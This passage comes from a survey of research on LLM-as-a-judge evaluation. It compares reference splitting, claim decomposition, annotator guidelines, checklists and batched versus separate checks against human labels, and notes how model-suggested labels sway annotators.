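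The list of facts accounts for only part of the gain. On a separate set of 131 omissions, the whole-note judge succeeded on 57.0% of pairs without a list and 63.4% with one in the prompt. A pipeline that had to mark each listed fact present or absent reached 78.6%. Fox and colleagues credit the list with about a third of the improvement and the separate verdicts with the rest. That estimate is rough, because the two lists were not identical and the judge without a list ranged from 50.8% to 60.3% across runs. The results still suggest that a judge should have to give a verdict on every fact, which the reference-splitting prompt also requires by asking for lists of covered and missing claims.

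People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and they caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes. The task was different, so the comparison is loose. If it holds, judges and annotators will disagree most often on incomplete texts, and a test set with few such texts will overstate how well a judge agrees with annotators.

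### The ranking under a looser label

Splitting the reference helps a judge catch more omissions, but it also makes the judge stricter. In the clinical study, no real note contained all of the roughly 62 facts on the list. A judge that flagged a note for any fact it did not fully cover would have flagged 98.7% of the clean notes.

The results were similar when the researcher in the question-answering experiment replaced the artificial ASQA candidates with 100 answers written by Opus and Sonnet. Each full answer was supposed to count as "supported", and a shortened version as "partially supported". Judges that split the reference accepted only 19 to 36% of the full answers. Their overall accuracy was one point above holistic judging with Opus as the judge and 5.5 to 7.5 points below it with the other two models. Splitting the candidate was less accurate than holistic judging with all three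 models.

The labels in this set are too unreliable to show which design is best. A faulty shortening rule left 25 of the 100 "shortened" answers unchanged except for an added period, and nobody checked that the full answers covered the reference. But the low acceptance rate does show how much an ordinary answer may have to include to match a long reference.

Asking for a breakdown can also change which label a judge gives more often without making it better at telling cases apart. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested judges that could answer "conflicting" when the evidence pointed both ways. Having them break the evidence down first reduced one-sided verdicts on conflicting evidence, but part of the reduction came from a general shift toward answering "conflicting", which also affected cases where the evidence was one-sided.

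The effect of the label's definition is clearest in a small check of 60 rows, 20 from each dataset, that the researcher labeled by hand for factual correctness. These labels matched the constructed ones on all the TruthfulQA and QAMPARI rows, but on only 11 of the 20 ASQA rows. In the other nine, the constructed label was "partially supported" and the researcher chose "supported". For example, one candidate correctly says that the states ratified the 13th Amendment on December 6, 1865, but the reference also says when Congress passed it, which the question didn't ask.

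Changing those nine labels reversed the order of the designs. The table shows how many of the 60 rows each got right:

| Judge | Standard | Split candidate | Holistic | Split reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Constructed | 53 | 55 | 59 |
| Opus 4.6 | Researcher's | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Constructed | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 | Researcher's | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | Constructed | 48 | 50 | 55 |
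| Gemini Flash Lite | Researcher's | 55 | 53 | 52 |

Candidate-splitting leads holistic judging by only one or two rows under the researcher's labels, which is too little to show that it is better. The labels came from one annotator, who may have known the constructed labels or the judges' answers. The sample also contained only ten incomplete ASQA answers. With nine of them counted as supported, a judge that called every ASQA answer "supported" would be right on 19 of 20 rows. Candidate-splitting's tendency to accept incomplete answers, which had lowered its accuracy before, raised it here.

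The reversal is informative despite the small margins, because the judges' verdicts were the same under both standards. Opus with the reference split had marked all nine disputed answers "partially supported", so it no longer agreed with the labels on those nine rows once they changed. It was still as good at finding missing facts, but under the new standard this no longer improved its agreement.

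### Defining "supported" first

The experiment's prompts never defined "partially supported". The constructed labels used it for an answer whose claims are all correct but which leaves something out. A judge that has split a candidate could reasonably take it to mean that some claims pass and others fail, and so call the one-date answer about the bridge "supported". Some of the measured error may therefore come from a misunderstanding that one sentence in the prompt could have prevented, though the researcher didn't test this.

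*Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark of questions about company filings, defines its labels more explicitly. "Partial" means that an answer is factually sound but lacks key information, and "incorrect" means that it contains errors or contradictions. A judge therefore has to look for omissions to tell "correct" from "partial" and for contradictions to identify "incorrect", and it can't do both well with a single list of claims.

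If "supported" means only that nothing in the answer conflicts with the reference, there is no reason to split the reference, but splitting the answer is worth testing against a holistic prompt. If it means that the answer includes everything in the reference, splitting the reference is the better starting point. A guideline that requires both needs both checks, and the losses from combining them in one call suggest running them separately. Fox and colleagues also conclude that added errors and omissions call for separate detectors.

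*Thomson* (2026) describes a judge for legal questions that works this way, with one process for each side and a combined score. In its developers' tests, holistic scores correlated at 0.35 with legal experts' scores, and those from RAGChecker, an existing claim-by-claim method, correlated at 0.38. Splitting text into claims was not enough to reproduce the experts' judgments.

Even a complete list of reference details does not show which omissions matter. Fox and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa of only 0.18 when two language models graded the importance of the same clinical details without written criteria. With a written rubric, kappa between two graders was 0.66, although this comparison used a different pair of models and a larger set of details.

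Clinicians and judges can also apply different standards of completeness. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with clinicians who had marked harmful omissions in 540 chatbot answers to medical questions. Across three models and several rubrics, the judges' AUC was between 0.49 and 0.56. AUC here is the chance that a judge ranks a complete answer above an incomplete one, so guessing would give 0.5. Clinicians treated an answer as complete if its omissions were too minor to require action, but at least half of the judges' false alarms, on this dataset and a second one, were about gaps that were not essential.

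Even when labels match, the standards behind them can differ. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could fall on a pregnant patient's abdomen, while the judge's was missing warnings about conditions such as preeclampsia. Their labels would count as agreeing, but a list of required facts based on the judge's reasons would have left out the clinician's concern.

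## Giving the judge the annotators' instructions

A judge may reach the clinician's verdict for the wrong reason because its prompt leaves out the criteria the clinicians used. An obvious remedy is to add the annotators' guideline to the prompt. Shin and colleagues tried this with the "Decompose, Decouple, Detach" guideline that Cresta's annotators had used on claims about customer conversations.

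They compared two kinds of prompt. The basic prompt is a one-sentence question about whether the conversation supports the claim. The step-by-step prompt has the judge split the claim and then apply the guideline's four checks, with "Customer was annoyed about slow delivery" as the worked example. Its wording differs slightly from the guideline's. For instance, it doesn't state outright that one failed part makes the whole claim non-factual.

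Each prompt came in two versions. One asks for a short written summary of the reasoning before the answer (and, with the steps, a list of the split claims), while the other asks only for "true" or "false". The team ran 17 models from 2024 and 2025 ten times per prompt, although two models trained specifically to detect false claims ran only one basic prompt each. These are average F1 scores for detecting the 65 non-factual claims among the 410:

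| Judge | Basic, answer only | Basic, with reasoning | Steps, answer only | Steps, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
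| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The steps and written reasoning together raised o1 from 0.80 to 0.86 and GPT-4o from 0.76 to 0.84, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.83 to 0.76. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest OpenAI model, performed poorly throughout. When it wrote out its reasoning, it caught only a fifth of the non-factual claims with either prompt. Shin and colleagues suspect that small models can't do the reasoning the task needs, and that asking them to reason more makes their judgments worse.

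### Gains that follow the model family

Without written reasoning, all eight OpenAI models scored 0.01 to 0.12 higher with the steps. Of the seven models from other companies tested with both prompts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 improved, DeepSeek-R1 stayed the same and the other five got worse. With written reasoning, the steps raised the scores of five of the eight OpenAI models. Among the other seven models, again one improved, one stayed the same and five got worse.

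Shin and colleagues adjusted the structure and formatting of the step-by-step prompt using only o1. They describe the edits as simple and acknowledge that other models might do better with a prompt adapted to them. Formatting that suits o1 may also suit OpenAI's other models, which would explain why the gains depended so closely on which company made the model. The basic prompt apparently wasn't tuned this way, so even o1's gain may come partly from the formatting.

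With the basic prompt and no written reasoning, o1 caught about 45 of the 65 non-factual claims and wrongly failed two or three factual ones. With steps and reasoning, it caught about 54 and wrongly failed seven. Claude Sonnet 4 caught about 57 either way, but the number of factual claims it wrongly failed doubled from about 14 to 28. Both judges became stricter, which helped o1 because it had been too lenient, but hurt Claude, which had not been. GPT-4o's improvement is better evidence that the steps help, since its precision rose from 0.84 to 0.91 and its recall from 0.69 to 0.79.

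The gains are also small in absolute terms. For o1, they amount to about four fewer errors in 410 claims, or a rise in Cohen's kappa from roughly 0.77 to 0.83. The paper's standard deviations, mostly 0.01 or 0.02, measure how much a judge's score varied between runs on the same claims, not how much it would vary with a different set of 65 non-factual claims.

The annotators' procedure helped some judges, mostly from the model family used to format the prompt, and four models from Google and Anthropic reached 0.83 with a basic prompt. These results therefore don't show that procedures that work for people generally work for judges. The gains also may not have come from splitting, because the steps came with evidence rules, as they did for the annotators. Without those rules, a judge with the basic prompt has to guess whether "annoyed" needs an explicit complaint. Testing a prompt with the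 evidence rules but no splitting would separate the two effects.

### How much detail a judge can use

If the evidence rules caused the improvement, detailed guidelines should help judges on other tasks too. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) tested this on eight datasets with human scores for 34 criteria. One prompt asked for a quality score from 1 to 5, another added the name of the criterion, such as "logicality", and a third added the annotation guideline's definition and its description of each score. For logicality, a story earned a 4 if it largely made sense "except one or two things".

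For GPT-4 Turbo, the correlation with human scores was 0.414 with the generic prompt, 0.468 with the criterion's name and 0.469 with the full guideline. The full guideline added almost nothing to the name, presumably because the model already interpreted the name in a similar way. The average correlations for the six general-purpose models tested with all three prompts were about 0.30, 0.34 and 0.36. Phi-3's correlation fell from 0.367 to 0.334 when it received the full guideline, while the small Llama 3 model's rose from 0.294 to 0.352.

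A detailed guideline helped most when the criterion was unusual. With the full guideline, the average correlation rose from 0.273 to 0.340 on a set of generated stories and from 0.349 to 0.392 on a set of step-by-step reasoning problems. It rose by only 0.007 on SummEval, where the criteria include fluency and coherence. This pattern suggests that a guideline would help with Cresta's claims, because its rules about implied evidence are hard to guess.

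However, correlation may understate the benefit. Descriptions of each score mainly define the boundary between, say, a 3 and a 4, and neither correlation nor Kendall's tau changes when all of a judge's scores shift by the same amount.

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had LLM judges mark trivia answers as correct or incorrect, given a list of accepted answers. Such a shift would show in these yes-or-no labels. The prompts ranged from 45 tokens with no guideline to 301 tokens with the guideline and examples. The three best judges, GPT-4 Turbo and two large Llama models, agreed slightly more with people when given more detail. The others agreed less as the instructions grew longer, possibly because they could not follow so many at once.

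The instructions had little effect on the best judges, even though these judges only partly shared the annotators' idea of a correct answer. For example, the annotators counted "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" as a wrong answer to a question asking for five Tudor monarchs, because it was not specific enough. GPT-4 Turbo rejected only 34% of such underspecified answers, compared with 98% of those naming the wrong person or thing. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the better judges are stable across prompts but hard to steer.

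### Testing whether the instructions matter

A judge can agree with annotators without following their guideline if the guideline matches how it would have judged anyway. One way to test whether the judge is following the guideline is to change the instructions and see whether the verdicts change.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 medical conversations but left the answers unchanged. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. In a second test, the team kept the criterion the same and compared the verdicts on two answers, one written to satisfy it and one written to violate it. The verdicts differed as they should in 37.7% of 493 pairs.

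A perfect judge could score below 100% on the first test, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its reverse. For example, an answer that never mentions a drug fails both a criterion that requires recommending it and one that requires advising against it. The second test avoids that problem, but it depends on another small model having written the answers properly. The judge still did poorly, but it was a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, so its result provides little evidence about current judges.

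A subtler change is to reverse a scale's numbering, so that 1 is the best score and 5 the worst, and then convert the scores back. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tested this on 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. To account for randomness, it compared the change in verdicts with the change between two runs on the original scale. Reversing the numbers always changed the verdicts at least as much as repeating the original prompt did, and the paper concludes that no judge it tested was fully immune. The judges apparently responded to the numbers as well as to the descriptions attached to them.

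Stronger models make such mistakes too. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 checking whether a programmer had combined similar tests. It passed the work because some tests had been combined, even though repetitive ones remained. Claude Opus 4.7 made the opposite mistake. It failed an answer that described a filter for copied code because the answer did not call the filter "necessary", although the criterion did not require that. These are selected errors, so they don't show how often current judges depart from a rubric.

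Judges and people can also read the same words differently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that one judge seldom gave the top score for factuality, "Entirely accurate", although human raters often did. On another dataset, all five judges gave the top score for coherence to five texts whose human labels were one level lower. The paper did not test other wordings, but even absolute terms such as "entirely" seem open to interpretation.

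Giving the judge and the annotators the same instructions can work fairly well. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a Llama judge and two experts used the same codebook to label how chatbots respond when users disagree with them. On the hardest label, which has four values, judge–human kappa was 0.52 and human–human kappa was 0.54. But on items where both experts agreed, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the judge's kappa, since a kappa of 0.52 requires raw agreement of at least 52%, and agreement is normally higher on items that people agree about. The judge–human kappa covers 320 responses and the experts' comparison only 100 of them, which may account for some of the difference. When the researchers merged the four values into two, the match rose to 85.2%, so the judge's errors were mostly in the codebook's finer distinctions.

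### Showing the judge what annotators decided

Some standards are hard to state as general rules in a guideline. For example, whether an AI assistant should mention a colleague's illness in an email depends on who is writing to whom and why. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave judges the annotators' decisions about the same situation.

Their dataset contains scenarios in which an assistant with access to private information must send a message or take some other action. For each scenario, at least two crowd workers compared two responses. They marked whether each response leaked sensitive information or omitted something the task needed, and explained why. The judge's prompt includes an instruction to treat these annotations as guidance, because annotators can disagree or miss things.

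The researchers labeled 60 responses carefully themselves and compared four judges, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with those labels. The table gives the average Cohen's kappa:

| What the judge saw | Leaks | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Annotations of the other response | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Annotations of both responses | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| No judge: the crowd's majority label | 0.62 | 0.39 |

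The second row matters most because in the third, the judge could see what people had said about the response it was judging, which it could not do for a new response. Tamber and colleagues make the same point. When they saw only the other response's annotations, all four judges improved on leaks and came fairly close to the crowd's agreement with the researchers. On omissions, two improved and two got slightly worse.

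Some of the gain on omissions may come from the other response itself, which can contain details that the first one lacks. The crowd workers used it this way because they did not see the full record of the assistant's work. Testing the judge with both responses but no annotations would show how much the human decisions added. The averages are also uncertain because the 60 responses come from only 30 scenarios.

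Annotations made the judges agree with one another much more. On new responses from 12 model runs, average inter-judge kappa rose from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 for omissions. The gain for leaks is more than twice the gain in agreement with the researchers' labels, although the two gains were measured on different responses. Judges that read the same annotations will agree more even where the annotations are wrong, so the gain in agreement with the researchers' labels is the better guide to accuracy.

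The method needs human annotations for every scenario, so it cannot judge answers to questions nobody has annotated. It suits a fixed test set that a developer will use many times to test new models.

### When annotators see the judge's labels

Information can also pass from the judge to the annotators. Many projects save time by having a model label the data first and asking people to correct its labels. The resulting labels are a poor test of that model because some of them came from the model itself.

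A large evaluation of search-based question answering at the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) used both methods. Assessors read a sentence from an answer and the first passage it cited, then marked the passage as giving full, partial or no support. On 22 topics they worked from scratch. On 14 other topics they saw GPT-4o's label and could change it. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared the assessors' labels with GPT-4o's. The kappas here follow from the percentages they published:

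| | From scratch | Editing GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence–passage pairs | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same label | 56.0% | 72.1% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Assessor "no support", GPT-4o "partial" | 15.1% | 8.5% |
| Assessor "no support", GPT-4o "full" | 5.9% | 6.3% |

If the two sets of topics were equally hard, the whole 16-point rise could have come from assessors accepting GPT-4o's label on a little over a third of the pairs they would otherwise have disputed. The last two rows suggest that they did so mainly when the choice was between neighboring labels. Those disputes became much rarer, while assessors overruled GPT-4o's most serious overstatements about as often as before. A suggested label is most likely to decide an assessor's answer in borderline cases, which are also where independent opinions matter most in a validation study.

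The two conditions used different topics, though, so some of the rise may have nothing to do with the suggestions. Some may also be real improvement. An independent assessor rechecked 537 disagreements from both conditions without seeing the earlier labels. On disagreements from the first condition, the independent assessor agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. People working from scratch had sometimes missed support in the middle or at the end of a passage, and a label from GPT-4o could have prompted them to look again. One person's rechecks can't establish which labels were right, but they show that human mistakes affected the 56% figure.

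Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a better-controlled experiment. In their main test, crowd workers assigned themes such as vaccine hesitancy to the same 200 conversation excerpts, either without help or with suggestions from GPT-4. Five people labeled each excerpt in each condition, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Workers who saw suggestions often adopted them, which changed how common the themes were in the final labels. The models' measured performance rose significantly when they were graded against those labels.

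Workers took longer with the suggestions (66 to 79 seconds per excerpt) than without them (54 seconds), partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. They felt more confident with the suggestions but failed simple comprehension checks about as often. These themes are open to interpretation, so suggestions probably sway people more than they would on a date or a name.

An annotator who accepted all of a judge's suggested labels would agree perfectly with it, however bad the judge was. So 72% agreement on edited labels can't be compared with 56% on independent ones, or with agreement between people who worked alone. The same caution applies to the human claim lists in *FActScore* and *Factcheck-Bench*, which annotators made by editing a model's splits. Editing may still be a sensible way to produce a dataset, but testing the judge requires at least a sample that people labeled without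 seeing its output.

Unaided labeling also has drawbacks. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, points out that people tire, miss details and change their standards as they go. Dietz proposes having experts first mark the information a good answer needs, then using a model only to tidy the wording and find matches. People still choose the standard, though an expert who sees the model's matches while revising the wording may adapt to what the model can find.

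Another solution is to show the model's output only after the annotator has committed to a label. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what a text reveals about its speaker, did this and found the model useful for catching omissions. In earlier routine work, annotators had rarely applied a label wrongly but had often missed about half of the cases where it belonged, at least among the disputed items the study rechecked. Tamber and colleagues also had annotators label first, then showed them only a list of what each response contained, with no opinion on whether the contents were private. A project that keeps both labels can use the first to measure agreement with the judge and the revised one in its dataset.

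## Splitting grading criteria into checklists

Even with the annotators' guideline in its prompt, a judge may still face one broad question, such as whether a text follows its instructions. Decomposing the standard replaces that question with several narrow ones. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, did this for 500 instructions, which became 2,250 yes-or-no checks. One instruction asks for ten hotel reviews and a summary of them, with several conditions on each. It became eight checks:

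1. Does the text contain hotel reviews?
2. Are there exactly ten, from ten different customers?
3. Is each review one sentence long?
4. Are five positive and five negative?
5. Does each begin with "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number?
6. Does a summary follow the reviews?
7. Is the summary two sentences long?
8. Does it capture the overall sentiment and the key points?

A single two-sentence review is enough to fail the third check. The text's score is the share of checks answered "yes". Most of these checks need little judgment, but the last one still leaves the rater to decide which points are key. Splitting a criterion separates the vague part from the rest but doesn't define it. For example, another instruction asks for a questionnaire to help guests write reviews, and one of its checks is whether the questionnaire is helpful.

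### Gains of different kinds

Qin and colleagues tested whether checks help people agree. Three experts in language processing gave 250 responses an overall score from 1 to 5, then answered the checks for the same responses. For each pair of responses to the same instruction, the team determined which one each expert had rated higher, or whether they tied. Agreement on these comparisons (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.284 with overall scores and 0.532 with checks.

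The experts always gave the overall scores first so that the checks would not influence those scores. They had therefore read every response once before starting the checks, which may explain some of the gain. The gain was also larger on simple instructions (0.241 to 0.537) than on complex ones (0.302 to 0.493). If checks mainly helped raters keep track of many requirements, a larger gain on complex instructions would be more likely.

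Two other methods from 2024 use checklists with LLM judges. TICK has a model write a new checklist for each instruction, while CheckEval splits broad criteria such as fluency into a fixed list of checks that it uses for every summary. *CheckEval* (2024) reports that average agreement among judge models rose by 0.45, but this figure doesn't measure agreement with human annotators. Simply listing sub-criteria in a rubric doesn't always raise agreement among judges.

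*AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) reran TICK and CheckEval with GPT-5 answering the checks. On 100 pairs of responses with a known human preference, TICK's checklists scored the preferred response higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10 and equal in 15. On 100 news summaries, the share of CheckEval's checks that a summary passed correlated with human scores, with coefficients from 0.54 for relevance to 0.81 for fluency. These results are respectable, but they don't show that the checklists improved agreement with human judgments, because neither test had GPT-5 judge the same texts without a checklist.

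### Comparing judges with and without a checklist

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) included that comparison in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* GPT-4o wrote checklists in six styles, including TICK's. Eight judges (GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters) then chose the better response in 885 pairs and scored the 250 *InFoBench* responses from 1 to 5. The judges answered the checklist questions and then gave their own verdict, so no formula turned the answers into a score.

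The team tried three policies: no checklist, a checklist every time, and a checklist only where ten runs without one gave inconsistent verdicts. In the pairwise comparisons, six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist. Selective use made a statistically significant difference there in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist style, but in none of them on the 1-to-5 scores. Every judge did best with some style of checklist on both tasks, but the best style varied from judge to judge. A developer who picks the best of six styles after seeing the results will overestimate the benefit.

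Furuhashi and colleagues also removed checks one at a time, using the smallest Qwen model as the judge. In checklists that had moved the judge away from the human scores, removing a check brought it closer again for about 40% of the checks. On manual review, they considered over 85% of these "negative" checks usable, and most of the usable ones overlapped with checks that people had written for the same instructions. They suggest that the human scores may be inconsistent, which is plausible because the experts' scores correlated with one another at only 0.35 on simple instructions and 0.52 on complex ones. Noise could also explain the result. The individual effects were mostly small, and if removing a check changed the judge's average score only at random, many checks would still look harmful.

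### One call per check or all at once

Developers can have a judge run every check in a single call or make a separate call for each one. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) compared both methods with holistic judging. They use the education term "analytic rubric" for a rubric that scores each criterion separately. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B judge student essays and the 250 expert-rated responses from *InFoBench*.

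They measured judge–human agreement with Kendall's tau. To compare two prompts, they resampled the data 1,000 times, calculated the difference in tau each time, and called it significant if the middle 95% of the differences excluded zero, with a stricter cutoff when comparing three prompts. These are the results for following instructions:

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 0.536 | 0.470 |
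| Holistic, with three examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| Checks, one call each | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Checks, all in one call | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| Checks, one call each, with three examples | 0.471 | 0.426 |

Putting all the checks in one call lowered agreement by almost two-thirds, a significant drop for both judges. The cause appears to be a bias toward "yes". Huynh and colleagues scored each check from the probabilities the judge assigned to "yes" and "no". These scores were heavily skewed toward "yes" in batched calls, while separate calls produced a distribution closer to the human one. If nearly every check scores near 1, the scores barely distinguish met requirements from unmet ones, though the judge may still match most of the human labels if most of them are also "yes".

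Huynh and colleagues attribute the problem to confirmation bias, in which early answers set the pattern for later ones. Shuffling the checks would be one way to test this. An earlier result from Qin and colleagues doesn't quite fit this explanation. They had GPT-4 answer checks one at a time in a continuing conversation, where it could see its previous answers. This worked better than a single batch or independent calls, though they give no figures and the model is now old. Both groups found batching worse than asking one check at a time, but they disagree about whether the judge should see its earlier answers.

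Grading each check in a separate call costs more than grading them all in one. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well AI systems read office files, each question about professional documents has about 45 checks. Three judges answer every check independently, which produces roughly 135 verdicts per response.

Batching mattered less on essays. Huynh and colleagues used three sets of school essays and 13 analytic criteria, such as organization and word choice. With Llama, separate calls were significantly better on 11 criteria and worse on none. With GPT-4o, they were better on six and worse on four. In the second and third sets, batched agreement fell over the first three criteria and recovered on the fourth, which Huynh and colleagues suggest is an effect of position. But GPT-4o's agreement followed the same pattern in separate calls,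 where the criteria have no order, so the third criterion, language, is probably just harder to judge.

### When the holistic rubric is complicated

Whether the analytic rubric did better than the holistic one on essays depended on the essay set and the judge. The table gives tau for the holistic rubric with its original examples, and the average tau over the analytic criteria:

| Essays | Judge | Holistic | Analytic, one call | Analytic, separate calls | Separate calls, with context and examples |
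|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Persuasive | Llama | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| About a text, general rubric | GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| About a text, general rubric | Llama | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| About a text, specific rubric | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| About a text, specific rubric | Llama | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

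With GPT-4o, four of the five batched criteria for persuasive essays had higher agreement than the holistic score, compared with one of four in each of the other sets. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the complexity of the holistic rubrics explains the difference. For persuasive essays, raters must weigh elaboration, organization, fluency and awareness of the audience in a single score on a six-point scale. The other two rubrics are simpler, so splitting them may add more work than it removes.

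That explanation is reasonable for GPT-4o, but Llama's results don't support it. On the same persuasive essays, Llama's agreement was higher with the complicated holistic rubric than with any single criterion, no matter how the team presented the criteria. Three rubrics are also too few to separate the effect of complexity from other differences between the essay sets.

### Two sets of human labels

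Both tables compare results from holistic prompts with people's overall scores, and results from analytic prompts with people's answers on separate criteria. Taus of 0.536 and 0.464 therefore don't show which method comes closer to one correct answer, and Huynh and colleagues didn't test whether the difference was significant.

The two sets of labels differ considerably. For essays, the overall scores and the criterion scores come from separate projects with different raters. One criterion for persuasive essays covers spelling and grammar, which raters must ignore under the holistic rubric. For the instructions, the same three experts gave both kinds of label, but the rankings from their checks and their overall scores agreed at a tau of only about 0.53 to 0.55.

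The judge's scores also come from probabilities and rarely tie, while human yes-or-no labels tie constantly, and the paper's version of tau penalizes the judge for those ties. A judge that scored every item humans marked "yes" above every item they marked "no" would reach only 0.71 if half the labels were "yes", and 0.57 if 80% were. The paper doesn't make entirely clear whether its analytic figures for instructions compare single checks or the share of checks passed. If they compare single checks, 0.464 may be fairly close to the highest possible value. The drop from batching is still real, because both figures use the same human labels.

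An additional analysis in the paper avoids most of these problems by comparing both kinds of judge output with the same human overall scores. On the instructions, GPT-4o's agreement with those scores was 0.536 for holistic scoring, 0.474 for checks asked separately and 0.34 for batched checks. Llama's figures were 0.470, 0.421 and 0.183. On essays, the best-equipped analytic prompt did better than the holistic one in three of the six combinations of judge and essay set, by 0.015 at most, and worse in the other three, by up to 0.106. These figures depend partly on the rule for combining the criteria, but splitting the rubric did not generally bring either judge closer to the grades people gave whole texts. Both models date from 2024, so current judges may do better, particularly with batched checks.

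### Examples help and elaboration hurts

The last column of the essay table shows results for separate calls that also included context from the original grading instructions and three sample essays with high, medium and low scores. The context included, for example, an instruction to score what a student finished even if the essay seems incomplete. Agreement rose significantly on all 13 criteria with GPT-4o, but with Llama it rose significantly on only two and fell on three. The team added the context and the examples together, so their separate effects are unknown.

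The same change made no significant difference to either judge on the instructions. This may be because the examples came from other instructions with their own checks, whereas each sample essay answered the same assignment as the essays being graded. An example seems to help most when it shows how to apply the criterion being graded.

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, tested examples inside the criteria themselves. Their benchmark has 101 questions for AI systems that search the web and write long reports, with 2,593 criteria written entirely by people. Nine annotators labeled 303 reports. The team then compared the annotators' labels with a judge's, using three versions of the criteria: without examples, with a few short ones in parentheses (a relevant study or policy, for instance), and with a language model's rewording and elaboration. These are the macro-F1 scores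 when each criterion is either met or not met:

| System that wrote the reports | No examples | Short examples | Model-written elaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

Adding short examples raised the judge's score by one to three points. Elaborating the criteria lowered it by about 20, leaving it not far above the roughly 0.5 expected from coin-flipping. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the rewriting shifted the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. The annotators probably worked from the original wording, in which case the judge was applying a different standard from theirs. This is a reason not to rewrite criteria for the judge or the annotators alone. It doesn't show that models write bad criteria, and most of the GPT-4o checks that Furuhashi and colleagues reviewed were sensible.

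Allowing "partially satisfied" as a third answer also lowered macro-F1 from 0.72–0.76 to 0.53–0.57 across three judges, including GPT-5. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity. Some of the difference is automatic, because merging two of the three labels removes every disagreement between them, but a yes-or-no check also avoids having to define "partially".

People also find it hard to write good checks. Shaik and colleagues found that experts reliably wrote correct answers but needed several rounds to turn them into usable checks. Common faults were duplicate, compound, ambiguous and overly broad checks. In the library example, a compound check might ask whether the date and the motive are both right, so a failed check wouldn't show which one is wrong. A duplicate check would count the wrong date twice.

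### From checks to an overall grade

An LLM judge can do well on individual checks. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the open model GPT-OSS-20B to check solutions to math problems. On 664 checks from 100 solutions, it agreed with two human annotators' labels 89.3% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.76). That is good agreement for a small model, though both annotators were on the team that built the system.

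Agreement on the overall grade can be much lower than on individual checks, partly because errors accumulate. In *InFoBench*, GPT-4 matched the experts' majority label on 89% of checks. But when Qin and colleagues used the checks to rank two responses or call a tie, GPT-4 reached the experts' result 59% of the time. Many responses differ by just one or two checks, so a single wrong answer can break a tie or create one. On the complex instructions, GPT-4 was right on 87% of checks. If errors were independent, it would get all twelve answers right about 19% of the time for two responses with six checks each. Some errors don't change the ranking, and GPT-4 reached the experts' result for 52% of the pairs of responses to complex instructions.

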